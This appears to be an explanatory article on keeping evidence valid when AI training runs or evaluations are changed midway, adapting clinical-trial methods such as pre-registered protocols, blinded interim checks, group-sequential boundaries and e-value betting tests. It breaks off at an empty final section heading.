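# Keeping evidence valid when people change an AI training run or evaluation midway

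## What goes wrong when decisions depend on interim results

Training a large AI model can take weeks, and the people running it rarely wait until the end to look at the results. They watch the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) and score partly trained versions of the model on test questions. Based on what they find, they change the data, lower the learning rate, discard a faulty question, abandon a version that is doing badly, or stop altogether. An *interim result* is a result that people see while a training run or an evaluation is still going on. A *mid-course change* is a change they make to a run, a measure or a test set after it has started. Such changes can make later numbers misleading or false findings more likely. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1950s, mostly for medical trials, and much of what they found also applies to AI.

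Researchers commonly change training runs in response to interim results. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training 2*, note that researchers already steer their runs with improvised tools, and describe an open-source system that lets people, scripts or AI agents alter a run in progress. Often researchers have little choice: *Interactive Training* (2025), on the system's first version, lists unstable loss and weak performance on particular tasks among the problems that arise midway. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), on a language model for European languages, reports that the developers scored the model on a Polish and an English benchmark suite at set intervals throughout training. They had noticed that a falling score usually pointed to a fault in the data and rarely recovered on its own, so waiting until the end would have wasted computing time.

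Teams have good reason to watch interim results. Problems arise when a team uses those results to make decisions and then presents the same results as evidence that its method works.

### A new recipe against a baseline

Suppose a team is comparing two recipes for post-training, the stage in which developers use examples and rewards to shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large amount of text. One is the team's standard recipe, the baseline, and the other is a new one that the team hopes is better. The team trains two copies of the same pretrained model, one with each recipe, for 5,000 steps. Every 500 steps it saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model at that point in its training. It scores every checkpoint on the same 1,000 test questions, using the same *harness* (the software, prompts and tools through which testers run a model). The team sees the scores during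 training and may intervene at any time.

The team has to define what it is trying to find out before a score can answer the question. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate its *estimand*. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) applies the idea to AI scores, where the mix of tasks, the grader and the budget are all part of the quantity. The team's estimand could be the difference between the two final checkpoints in the share of questions they answer correctly at the first attempt, with a named grader and harness. The share would be over all questions of the kind from which the team drew its 1,000.

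The 1,000 questions are only a sample of that kind, so the measured gap will be off by some amount. Suppose the baseline answers 600 correctly, and on 200 questions one model is right and the other is wrong. The gap between the models then has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points (the square root of 0.2/1,000), and in a conventional test at the 5% level, a gap above about 2.8 points counts as a difference. If the two models are equally good, chance will still produce a gap that large one time in twenty. Declaring a difference when there is none is a *type I error*. The probability of making at least one type I error in a set of tests is the *family-wise error rate*, which is 5% for a single test and 64% for twenty independent tests.

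Decisions that depend on interim results can raise the false positive rate, bias the estimate of the gap, or change the estimand without changing its name. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others.

### More false positives

Suppose the team has finished training and scores the two final checkpoints in batches of questions. After each batch, it runs the 5% test on everything scored so far, and it declares a winner as soon as the result is significant. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated how often this procedure declares a winner when there is no true difference and the tests are equally spaced. The right-hand column of the table below adds the error rate for the same number of unrelated tests, for comparison.

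| Looks at accumulating data | Chance of at least one false positive | Same number of independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |

If a team tests for a difference halfway through and again at the end, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The final test reuses the halfway data, so these errors overlap, and in about 1.7% of cases both tests give a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 5 + 5 − 1.7, or 8.3%. Each additional look adds less to this chance, but with no limit on the number of looks it rises to 100%, so a team that keeps testing will eventually find a significant difference even when no real one exists.

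*A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* observes that researchers who add participants and test again often believe this is a legitimate way to increase a study's power. Interim analysis was also common in medicine. Pocock reported a survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 of which included an analysis of the results while the trial was in progress. Of the 38 trials with information on stopping rules, 22 had none.

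Pocock also worked through a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, as if its results had been analyzed five times. At the third analysis, the response rates were nearly equal, at 18 of 40 patients and 17 of 36. At the fifth, they were 23 of 67 and 31 of 59, a difference that would have been significant at the 5% level in a single test. But it did not meet the stopping boundary, a stricter threshold that allows for the number of analyses, and Pocock called the advantage interesting but inconclusive.

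These figures apply well to an AI evaluation run in batches, and *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) proposes a method for that setting whose reported statistics account for "peeking". They apply less well to the team's ten checkpoints, because each checkpoint is a different model and all of them answer the same 1,000 questions, so no fresh data accumulate. If the gap between the recipes hardly changes from one checkpoint to the next, ten tests amount to little more than one and the error rate stays near 5%. If the ten gaps varied independently, it would be 40%. The error rate for a real run lies somewhere between, and a team cannot tell where without estimating how strongly its checkpoints' scores move together.

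### Estimates that come out too large

Now suppose the new recipe is truly one point better. The team tests after 500 questions, half the total, and stops if the result is significant. The standard error at that point is 2 points, so the team can stop in the new recipe's favour only if the measured gap exceeds 3.9 points. Any result that leads it to do so therefore overstates the advantage by a factor of about four or more. The team would be right that the new recipe is better, but the inflated estimate could mislead it when deciding whether the recipe is worth its extra cost.

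The general reason for such overestimates, according to ICH's draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), is that a trial that may stop early for success is more likely to stop when the data are extreme. Selection has a similar effect. If the team reports the highest-scoring of its ten checkpoints, it will tend to report one that was lucky as well as good, which is known as the winner's curse. According to the ICH draft, the overestimate persists even when people choose by another measure that they expect to predict the main one. So the team might still overestimate accuracy if it chose its checkpoint by a judge's ratings of the same answers.

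Such numbers arose naturally in the runs that Zhang and colleagues published. In a reinforcement-learning exercise where an AI agent adjusted the settings, accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 0.032 in a reference round to 0.232 in the best later round. Much of that rise may be real, but the higher figure is the best of several scores, and Zhang and colleagues caution that their scores are not controlled comparisons.

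### A different quantity under the same name

More data reduces the noise in an estimate, and a stricter threshold reduces false positives, but neither helps when what the metric measures has changed. If the team replaces its grader at step 2,500, a jump in the curve at that step may come entirely from the new grader rather than from training. The final score, however precise, measures correctness by the new grader's criteria.

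Huang shows how much this can matter. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of agents' attempts at tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under experts' labels, while GPT-4o ranked first under labels from a small judge model, GPT-4o-mini. On another benchmark, tau2-bench, allowing four attempts instead of one raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points, several times the gap that the team in the example hopes to detect. The number of questions also matters. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes a monitoring program that will not subtract a score on 512 examples from one on 3,440, because these are "different measurements" and the gap could be an artefact of the inputs.

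Drug trials have a formal rule against silent changes of this kind. ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, a trade summary of the ICH guideline on estimands, notes that a change to the estimand has to appear as an amendment to the protocol. The old and new estimands are still different quantities, but readers can see from the amendment that there are two.

### Why a good reason is not enough

Most midway changes have a decent reason, and people tend to treat that reason as a defence. Suppose a new recipe is two points behind at the halfway point. The team reads through its wrong answers, finds that the grader rejects correct answers written as fractions, and fixes the grader. The new recipe is now ahead. The fix was right, but the team went looking for a fault because its favourite was losing. Had the new recipe been ahead, nobody would have read the answers, and any fault that helped it would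 still be there. If the team would accept a win under either the old grader or the new one, it has two chances to pass the 5% test, and its false positive rate is between 5% and 10%.

Medicine has starker examples. A trial's organisers may enlarge it because the early effect looks promising, which is a sensible use of money. But according to the ICH draft, the type I error can more than double if they then analyse the data in the conventional way. The analysis still needs correcting when the reason for a change comes from outside the study. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* considers trials that must switch their main outcome measure for external reasons, not because the new measure looks better. In one of its settings, a naive test gave false positives about 6% of the time, and a corrected test about 2.5%.

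The reason for a change, then, does not show whether the results influenced the choice. A *result-dependent change* is made by someone who has seen the results it affects, while a *blinded change* is made without knowing how the compared systems were doing. If the team had checked all 1,000 answer keys before scoring anything, its corrections would have been blinded and could not have favoured either recipe because of its score. They would still have altered the estimand, because correcting the keys changes the test.

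The ICH draft counts pooled data as blinded, but not data split by treatment with the names hidden behind labels such as A and B, because anyone who sees that A is ahead can act on it. The team could look at how often the two models disagree, without learning which was right more often, and work out from that how many questions it needs.

The draft also describes how people who know the interim results behave differently, in ways "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for". For example, doctors enrol different kinds of patients, and patients drop out of an arm they believe is failing. In AI work, interim results don't affect how test questions behave, but they can affect how engineers do. A team that sees its new recipe ahead may spend another week debugging it and leave the baseline as it was.

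When researchers disclose that interim results influenced a decision, readers can at least take that into account. *StopLoss* (2026), a paper on teaching AI agents to predict failure and stop early, states that one of its experiments was an extension "decided after inspecting the initial judge results" and was not in the original registration. It also reports that the extension collected 16,029 new scores and reused 8,124 old ones. Readers can then treat that experiment as exploratory and give more weight to the others.

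### Platform trials

Among medical researchers, those who run platform trials have had to face all these problems at once. A *platform trial* keeps running while treatments enter and leave under one protocol and share a control group. An ordinary trial compares two or three options, called *arms*, starts them all at the same time, and closes at a fixed size. *Adaptive Platform Trials* (2025), a manual from the Australian Clinical Trials Alliance (ACTA), describes the usual arrangement, in which a master protocol sets the common rules and further protocols or appendices cover particular groups of treatments.

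A new drug enters the trial when the organisers add it to the protocol, and from then on arriving patients may be randomly assigned to it. At planned interim analyses, an independent committee examines the results, which the investigators do not see. A drug is dropped if it looks hopeless and graduates if it does well enough, and another can then take its place. I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, works this way. It also assigns more patients to the drugs that are doing best in their genetic subgroup, and drops a drug when it has little chance of helping any subgroup. STAMPEDE has tested successive treatments for prostate cancer. Burdon, Jaki and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Clinical Trials*, note that new drugs need no new trial and that many comparisons share one control group, so fewer patients are needed overall.

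Each of these conveniences also creates a risk of error. Repeated looks at the data raise the false positive rate for every arm. Testing five arms once each at 5% can raise the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive, to as much as 23%. Because the arms share a control group, their errors tend to occur together. If the control patients happen to do badly, every drug looks good. Control patients who joined before a drug entered the trial, known as non-concurrent controls, may also differ from the patients now receiving it. Regulators would not accept results from such a trial unless its designers had fixed the decision rules beforehand and shown by simulation how often those rules would lead to wrong conclusions. Burdon and colleagues add that nobody should treat these designs as a licence for "following the data". The ICH draft likewise reserves the term "adaptive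 design" for changes planned before the trial starts.

### From patients to test items

The parts of a platform trial have rough counterparts in AI work.

| Platform trial | AI work | In the team's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | Model, checkpoint or recipe | The new post-training recipe |
| Control group | Baseline | The standard recipe, from the same pretrained model |
| Endpoint (the outcome measured) | Test score or reward | Share of questions answered correctly |
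| Patients | Test items | The 1,000 questions |
| Interim analysis | Scores before the end | Scores at each checkpoint |

AI teams can borrow methods from clinical trials, but the two settings differ in several ways, and the first difference favours AI. The same patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) note in *Challenges in Statistics* that the statistician Paul Holland called this "the fundamental problem of causal inference". Two models, however, can answer the same questions. In the team's case, this cuts the standard error of the gap between the models from about 2.2 points to 1.4. If each model answered a separate set of questions, the team would need 2.4 times as many per model for the same precision. The team can also rerun an old baseline next year under a new harness, whereas a trial cannot bring back its former patients and treat them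 afresh.

Reusing the same 1,000 questions repeats any chance quirks in how they were selected, without adding the new information that new patients bring to a clinical trial. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) states that inferring performance on unseen data requires evaluation data that are independent of the models. A team that keeps choosing training recipes by their scores on one set of questions gradually weakens that independence, even if no question ever enters the training data.

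Clinical trials and AI evaluations also differ in what counts as one case. A trial that gives a drug to a thousand patients tests the drug a thousand times. The team trained one model, so it has tested its recipe only once, even if that model answers a thousand questions. Those answers are like a thousand measurements of a single patient. They can show that this model is better than another, but showing that the recipe is better requires several training runs with different random seeds.

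Changing the endpoint of a clinical trial doesn't change the drug, but changing the reward in an AI training run changes the model, because the reward drives the training as well as measuring performance. If a trial alters a dose halfway, its statisticians can analyse the patients who enrolled afterwards separately. If a team alters the reward at step 2,500, both rewards affect every later checkpoint, and no subset of the test questions can separate their effects. The team has to return to the checkpoint saved before the change and train again. Even starting over with a new model may not remove the influence of earlier results. Zhang and colleagues began each round with a new model and optimizer, but their AI agent planned the round from a written summary of earlier settings, scores and lessons, so a good deal still carried over through the plan.

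## Writing the rules before the run starts

Most of the errors described so far arise because people decide what to do after they have seen results. A team can avoid many of these errors by writing down its decisions beforehand, including what it will do if things go wrong. In a platform trial, the master protocol sets the rules for all the arms: who may enter, which outcome counts, how the organisers assign patients, when they analyse the data, and what result leads them to drop an arm.

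ICH, the body through which drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common standards, lists what the organisers of an adaptive trial should settle before it begins. They should state the number and timing of the interim analyses, the kind of change that may follow, the expected rule for making it, the statistical methods, and the steps for keeping interim results confidential. If an interim result may determine which of several estimands (precise definitions of the effect being measured) the trial uses, they have to define every candidate in advance. Similarly, an AI team that might switch graders would have to name both graders at the start.

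A protocol can be good without having many rules. Mossop, Walmsley and colleagues reviewed 61 papers and interviewed 19 trial staff for *Practical guidance for conducting high-quality and rapid interim analyses* (2025). They found that a fairly simple design with few interim analyses may bring most of the benefit. They also recommend wording the protocol, where possible, so that it needs no amendment whatever an interim analysis shows. An AI team can check its own draft for this by looking for any result that would leave the team unsure what to do.

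### A protocol for the two recipes

The team comparing two post-training recipes could fit its protocol on one page. The version below makes one change to the team's original plan. The team now saves the 1,000 test questions for the end and tracks progress on 300 others, instead of scoring every checkpoint on the test questions.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The difference between the two step-5,000 checkpoints in the share of questions they answer correctly at the first attempt, over all questions of the kind sampled |
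| Arms | The new recipe and the standard recipe, one run each, from the same pretrained model |
| Primary measure | Correct or incorrect, according to grader version 3 |
| Test sets | 1,000 final questions (version 1.0), which nobody scores before step 5,000, and 300 separate monitoring questions |
| Harness | Version 2.4, with the same prompt, temperature and token limit for both models |
| Interim checks | A script scores both models on the monitoring questions every 500 steps; only the check at step 2,500 can lead to a decision |
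| Access | One colleague outside the training team holds the final questions and the monitoring scores; the engineers see the training loss and error messages |
| If training becomes unstable | When the loss in either run stays 20% above its recent average for 50 steps, the engineers return both runs to their last checkpoints and halve both learning rates |
| If the new recipe does badly | When it is at least 5 points behind at step 2,500, the colleague recommends stopping it; if the team stops, it reports that the recipe failed |
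| If a question looks faulty | Reviewers who have seen neither model's answers decide before the final scoring, and the team removes the question for both models |
| Any other change | The team records the change and what it had seen by then, and labels the comparison exploratory |
| Final analysis | One test; the team calls the new model better if it leads by more than 1.96 standard errors (about 2.8 points), and reports the gap and its 95% interval in any case |
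| Safety condition | The new model complies with none of 300 harmful requests |
| Scope of the claim | These two models; a claim about the recipes needs more training runs |

If the two final models are equally good, the new one will win the final test about 2.5% of the time. The check at step 2,500 cannot raise that figure, because it uses different questions and can only eliminate the new recipe. If the new recipe is as good as the old one, the check would lead to a recommendation to drop it about 3% of the time.

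The team may ignore that recommendation, for example because the new recipe is slow to start but improving fast. ICH generally recommends such non-binding rules for stopping a treatment that looks hopeless. A binding rule lets the organisers set a slightly easier final threshold, because stopping early removes some arms that would have ended as false positives. If they then continue an arm that the rule required them to stop, the easier threshold lets through too many false positives.

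Writing the protocol also forces the team to work out, before it pays for training, how small an advantage it can reliably detect. With 1,000 questions, it has an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 4 points, but only about a 10% chance of detecting an advantage of 1 point. It would need about 3,900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 2 points.

### Which mistake to guard against

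In the final test, the team assumes that the new model is no better unless there is strong evidence that it is. Statisticians call this starting assumption the null hypothesis. "No improvement" is a sensible null hypothesis for a claim about capability, where the mistake to avoid is a false positive. If the test is too small, the team will probably miss a real gain, but nobody will rely on a false claim as a result.

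For a safety claim, the serious mistake is false reassurance, so the null hypothesis should be that the model is unsafe. Suppose a team will accept a model that complies with up to 1% of harmful requests. The team could presume that the model meets this limit and reject it only if it complies too often for chance to explain. Or it could presume that the model exceeds the limit and call it safe only if a model exactly at the limit would have less than a 5% chance of doing as well. The table shows each rule's chance of passing a model that actually complies with 3% of harmful requests.

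| Harmful requests tested | Passes if presumed safe | Passes if presumed unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 0% |
| 100 | 65% | 0% |
| 300 | 20% | 0.01% |

A developer who presumes a model is safe until tests show otherwise can improve a bad model's chances of passing by testing it less. If the developer instead presumes the model is unsafe, even a perfect result on 20 or 100 requests isn't enough, because a model with a failure rate at the 1% limit would get through 100 requests without a failure 37% of the time. That chance first falls below 5% at 299 requests, so the sample protocol uses 300.

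A small test now puts the developer at a disadvantage. A model that complies with only 0.1% of harmful requests would still fail the 300-request test about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 requests, the developer could allow four failures and the same model would pass more than 99% of the time, so a developer with a safe model has a reason to test more. These figures assume that the requests are a random sample of those the model will receive. Attackers search for requests that work, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to attack.

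How to interpret a trial of AI help in a biology laboratory depends on the null hypothesis. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Together, the tasks modelled the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

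That result is no evidence that the models helped, and only weak evidence that they did not. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chances. If AI had truly doubled them, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more often than not. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial had limited power because so few people finished. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A regulator who would tolerate any improvement short of a doubling could not conclude from either analysis that the improvement was that small.

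The trial is a better example of how registration limits the choice of results. Hong and colleagues registered their primary outcome in advance and their statistical analysis plan before unblinding, when they could first compare the groups. In one task, growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Researchers free to choose their headline result afterwards could have chosen the second comparison. A plan can prevent this even if researchers register it after a trial has started, provided that nobody who writes it has seen results by group.

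### Who may see the results

In a drug trial, a separate group of statisticians prepares the interim results for an independent data monitoring committee. ICH strongly recommends that nobody else see them. The committee advises the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) to continue, drop a dose or recruit more patients, and the sponsor can usually act on that advice without seeing the results. Mossop and colleagues use the term "firewalls" for the barriers between people who see the interim results and people who don't. They recommend that trial teams decide early who will see unblinded data, who will stay blinded and who will talk to the committee.

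A decision can reveal the result that led to it. If a trial's new size depends on the effect measured so far, anyone who knows the formula can calculate that effect from the size. ICH suggests using rules that give the same decision for a wide range of results, and keeping the details in a confidential document. The sample protocol follows the first suggestion. When both runs continue past step 2,500, the engineers can infer that the new recipe is probably not far behind, but not whether it is ahead.

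Few AI teams can appoint a monitoring committee, but most can find one colleague who works on neither recipe. That colleague can hold the test questions and scores and tell the team only the decisions. If no one is available, a script can do the scoring and print "continue" or "consider stopping". Either way, the team should record everyone who opens the scores, as ICH expects of a sponsor who obtains access to interim results. The colleague also needs permission to report dangerous model behavior immediately. A clinical trial's monitoring committee has a comparable duty because it protects patients as well as data.

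The firewall will have one gap, because engineers must watch a run's loss to keep the run going, and the loss may give them a hint about which recipe is doing better. The sample protocol therefore requires them to treat both runs alike when either becomes unstable. An engineer who suspects that the new recipe is struggling is then not allowed to help that run alone.

### Trying the rules on simulated data

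A rule that looks harmless can raise the false positive rate, and a team can check for this by simulation before using the rule. The team generates artificial results for two equally good models, applies every rule in the protocol as it would to real data, and records whether it declares a winner. It repeats this many times, and the share of repetitions that end with a winner is an estimate of the false positive rate.

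Suppose a member of the team proposes scoring 500 more questions and testing all 1,500 if the new model finishes ahead but not significantly so. The team can check this rule with a simulation of two equally good models. In each repetition, a program draws 1,000 questions, has the models disagree on a fifth of them, and picks the winner of each disagreement at random with equal odds. If the new model leads by more than 1.96 standard errors, that is a false positive. If it leads by less, the program adds 500 questions and tests all 1,500. The false positive rate is about 3.8%, compared with the intended 2.5%. The team can then drop the proposal, score 1,500 questions from the start, or set a stricter threshold that allows for two tests.

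ICH suggests that it may take 100,000 or more repetitions to estimate a type I error rate precisely enough. With 1,000, an estimate near 2.5% has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, so the team could easily mistake a rate of 3.5% for an acceptable one. With 100,000, the standard error is 0.05 points.

Some rules are harder to simulate because their error rate depends on facts the team does not know, such as how closely the scores of successive checkpoints move together. The team can take that pattern from an old pair of runs. For each question, the team tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps the two models' records of right and wrong answers across all checkpoints. The shuffled data favour neither model, but the scores of successive checkpoints still move together as they did in the real runs.

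ICH cautions that nobody can simulate every set of conditions under which a treatment has no effect, and it expects extra justification for designs whose error rates are estimated by simulation. A simulation also covers only what is in the rules, so it will not show that an engineer spent an extra week debugging the favoured recipe.

Mossop and colleagues also recommend using simulated data to show the decision-makers a few invented interim results, along with the action the rules would require for each. Someone may object that they would never drop an arm on such evidence. It is better to have that argument before the trial, while the team can still change the rule without having seen any real results.

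### What regulators require

Drug companies have to show much of this work to regulators. ICH wants them to submit the plan before the trial begins, with a full report of any simulations the design depends on. When they apply to sell the drug, they should add the interim results, the decisions they took, any departures from the rules and the committee's minutes.

These expectations are not yet final. ICH's assembly endorsed E20 as a draft on 25 June 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced it as draft guidance that September in the Federal Register (2025). The programme for a conference session on 17 September 2026, the American Statistical Association's *Navigating ICH E20* (2026), still described it as a draft. RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* summarises another ICH announcement, made on 19 November, and mentions the adoption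 of a guideline on drug stability, but not of E20.

Existing regional guidance remains valid until ICH adopts a final text. In the United States, that guidance is FDA's *Adaptive Design Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biologics Guidance for Industry* (2019). Mossop and colleagues note that it also recommends that the protocol describe the design in full. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and companies may take another approach if it satisfies the relevant statutes.

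EU pharmaceutical groups have complained that companies would have to do more to justify an adaptive design than a conventional one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). AI teams would have a similar complaint if a protocol took longer to write than the run took to finish. For a comparison as small as the one between two recipes, a page of rules and an afternoon of simulation should be enough.

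### Work that nobody can plan

Only the step that confirms a finding needs fixed rules. Many researchers would say that their work cannot be planned at all, and that is true of exploration, because its purpose is to find out which data will cause trouble or which flaw in a reward the model will exploit. ICH similarly lets protocols for early drug trials set out general principles instead of specific rules, because separate trials will usually check the findings. An AI team can change anything while it searches for a good recipe. Once it has one, it can freeze the recipe, write the protocol, train again from new random seeds and score the results on questions it has not used before.

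That answer is less useful for the largest training runs, which a developer may be able to afford only once, but the developer can still commit to a prediction. Marin, an open project that trains language models, made "evidence-driven changes mid-flight" to an earlier model with 32 billion parameters. Before a later, larger run, it published a forecast. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time. The run finished with a lower loss than predicted.

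Marin had a similar success with another model, the 25-billion-parameter Delphi. The team forecast its final loss by fitting a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to computing power, to much smaller runs. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports that the registered forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and needed a 300th of the run's computing power.

Because the forecasts were on record, the team could not refit its formula after seeing the result and present the fit as a prediction. Registering a margin of error makes such a forecast a stricter test, because a loss far below the prediction is also a forecasting error. A forecast also assumes a particular recipe. If the team changes the recipe midway and the loss still matches the prediction, the change may only have offset an error in the forecast.

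## Checking results during the run and stopping early

The protocol for the two recipes allows a single test, after the team has scored all 1,000 final questions. If the new model is far better, the first few hundred questions would have been enough to show it, and the rest may be expensive if each answer needs a human grader or each task takes an agent an hour. A team can test during the run and stop early without raising its false positive rate, as long as it requires stronger evidence than it would for a single test. The strength required depends on whether the team plans its tests in advance or wants to be free to test after every question.

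### Planned looks

Suppose the team scores the questions in five batches of 200 and tests after each batch. With the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, its chance of a false positive would be 14%. Pocock's method uses the same higher threshold at every look, which is 2.41 standard errors for five looks. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and falls at each look. Either method brings the false positive rate back to 5%. The table shows the lead each method requires if, as before, the models disagree on a fifth of the questions.

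| Questions scored | Pocock threshold | Lead needed | O'Brien–Fleming threshold | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.41 | 7.6 points | 4.56 | 14.4 points |
| 400 | 2.41 | 5.4 points | 3.23 | 7.2 points |
| 600 | 2.41 | 4.4 points | 2.63 | 4.8 points |
| 800 | 2.41 | 3.8 points | 2.28 | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2.41 | 3.4 points | 2.04 | 2.9 points |

If a team uses the O'Brien–Fleming boundary and never stops early, its final test is almost the same as a single test at the end, which requires a lead of 2.8 points. With Pocock's boundary, a final lead of 3 points is not enough, though it would pass the single test. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point advantage, the team needs to be ready to score up to about 1,030 questions with O'Brien–Fleming and 1,230 with Pocock. If the true advantage is 4 points, the team will stop after about 800 questions on average with either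 boundary.

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary suits most evaluations, because it loses little statistical power and lets a team stop early only when the evidence is overwhelming. Pocock's boundary is better when each question is expensive and the team expects a large effect. If the true advantage is 8 points, a team using Pocock's boundary can stop after the first 200 questions more than half the time, compared with about 2% of the time under O'Brien–Fleming.

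Both schedules assume equally spaced looks, but human graders often return their work in uneven batches. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this problem with *alpha spending*. The team decides beforehand how much of its 5% error rate it will have used by the time it has scored any given fraction of the questions. At each look, it sets the threshold so that the chance of a first false positive there equals the amount added since the previous look.

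If the team releases its false-positive budget at a constant rate and first looks after 300 questions, it can use 1.5% at that look, which gives a threshold of 2.43 standard errors. A second look at 700 questions releases another 2%, leaving 1.5% for the final test. A curve that imitates O'Brien–Fleming would release only 0.03% by 300 questions and 1.9% by 700, leaving 3.1% for the final test. The team must fix the total number of questions in advance, but not the number or timing of its looks. The results must not influence when it looks, so it can't add a look because the last one came close to the threshold.

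All these thresholds assume that each check uses new questions. When successive checkpoints are tested on the same questions, the team can divide the 5% by the number of tests, which is valid however strongly the scores are correlated. For ten checkpoints, the threshold is then 2.81 standard errors.

Stricter thresholds do not correct the overestimates that come from stopping early. A team that needs to know the size of the gain can score some fresh questions after stopping and base its estimate on those alone.

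### Betting against the null hypothesis

Planned looks are of little use to a team that wants to check after every question or does not know how many questions it will be able to run. It needs an *anytime-valid* test, which keeps its error guarantee however often people check the results and whenever they stop. Such tests usually rely on *e-values*. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) defines an e-value as a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can end up with 20 or more at most one time in twenty, because doing so more often would push the average above 1. A team that rejects the null hypothesis when the e-value reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% level, therefore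 has a type I error rate of at most α.

The team can run such a test on its two models by keeping a running total that starts at 1. It ignores every question that both models get right or both get wrong. It multiplies the total by 1.2 when only the new model is right and by 0.8 when only the old one is. If the models are equally good, these two outcomes are equally likely, so the average factor is 1 and the total is still an e-value after any number of questions.

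This alone would justify only one look. *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, justifies any number of looks. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, suppose a gambler plans to stop on reaching 20. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable, so the gambler's average final total is still at most 1, and the plan can succeed at most one time in twenty.

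The next table shows the total after 100 questions on which the models differ, and the p-value from an ordinary one-sided test planned for exactly 100 such questions.

| Wins for the new model | Running total | Ordinary p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 54% |
| 55 | 0.99 | 18% |
| 60 | 7.5 | 2.8% |
| 63 | 25 | 0.6% |
| 65 | 57 | 0.2% |

With 60 wins, the total is well short of 20, but the ordinary test would reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. At the hundredth question, the ordinary test needs 59 wins to reject it, and the betting test needs 63.

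The total may have been higher earlier. If the new model won 52 of the first 80 questions and only 8 of the last 20, the total was 25 after the eightieth question and then fell to 7.5. The team may still declare the new model better because the total passed 20 and Ville's inequality covers the whole history. Hartog and Lei call a method *always-valid* if it lets people look back and pick the best moment in this way.

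The team has to choose the size of each bet before it sees the answer. If the new model wins 60% of the questions on which the two differ, which here means a 4-point advantage, the total grows fastest with a stake of 0.2, as in the example. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses the same game with a stake of 0.5 to decide whether an AI agent should keep a change to its own prompt. With that stake, the total passes 20 after eight straight wins instead of 17 straight wins. But 60 wins in 100 would leave the total at 0.03, and in the long run it shrinks unless the new version wins more than 63% of the time. A team that does not know what advantage to expect can split its starting 1 among several stakes and add up the results.

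### What the freedom to stop costs

According to *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026), the number of observations a betting test needs at small error levels α is roughly log(1/α) divided by the average growth per observation in the logarithm of the total. If the new model wins 60% of the differing questions, the logarithm grows by an average of 0.020 per differing question. The total therefore needs about 150 differing questions to reach 20, or about 750 questions in all.

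If the team stops at 1,000 questions, with the models differing on about 200 of them, the total will reach 20 in roughly 76% of cases. A single one-sided test at the end would detect the same advantage about 86% of the time. The running total detects it less often because its 5% limit on false positives also covers later checks that the team never makes. If the two models are equally good, the total reaches 20 within 200 differing questions only about 3.6% of the time.

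Repeatedly checking an ordinary statistical bound can lead to many false certifications, as simulations in *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) show. In them, a developer declares what a model update will change and wants to certify that no more than 2% of inputs show changes outside that range. When the developer recalculated an ordinary bound after every 5 samples, it falsely certified 33% of updates that were exactly at the limit, instead of the intended 5%. An anytime-valid test of the 2% limit, which allows for repeated checks, did so 3.3% of the time, and a method that covers every possible limit at once did so 0.05% of the time. For an update that changed 1% of inputs outside the declared range, the method covering every limit needed a median of 2,340 samples, compared with 1,070 for the test of a single limit.

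### Ranking models on a fixed benchmark

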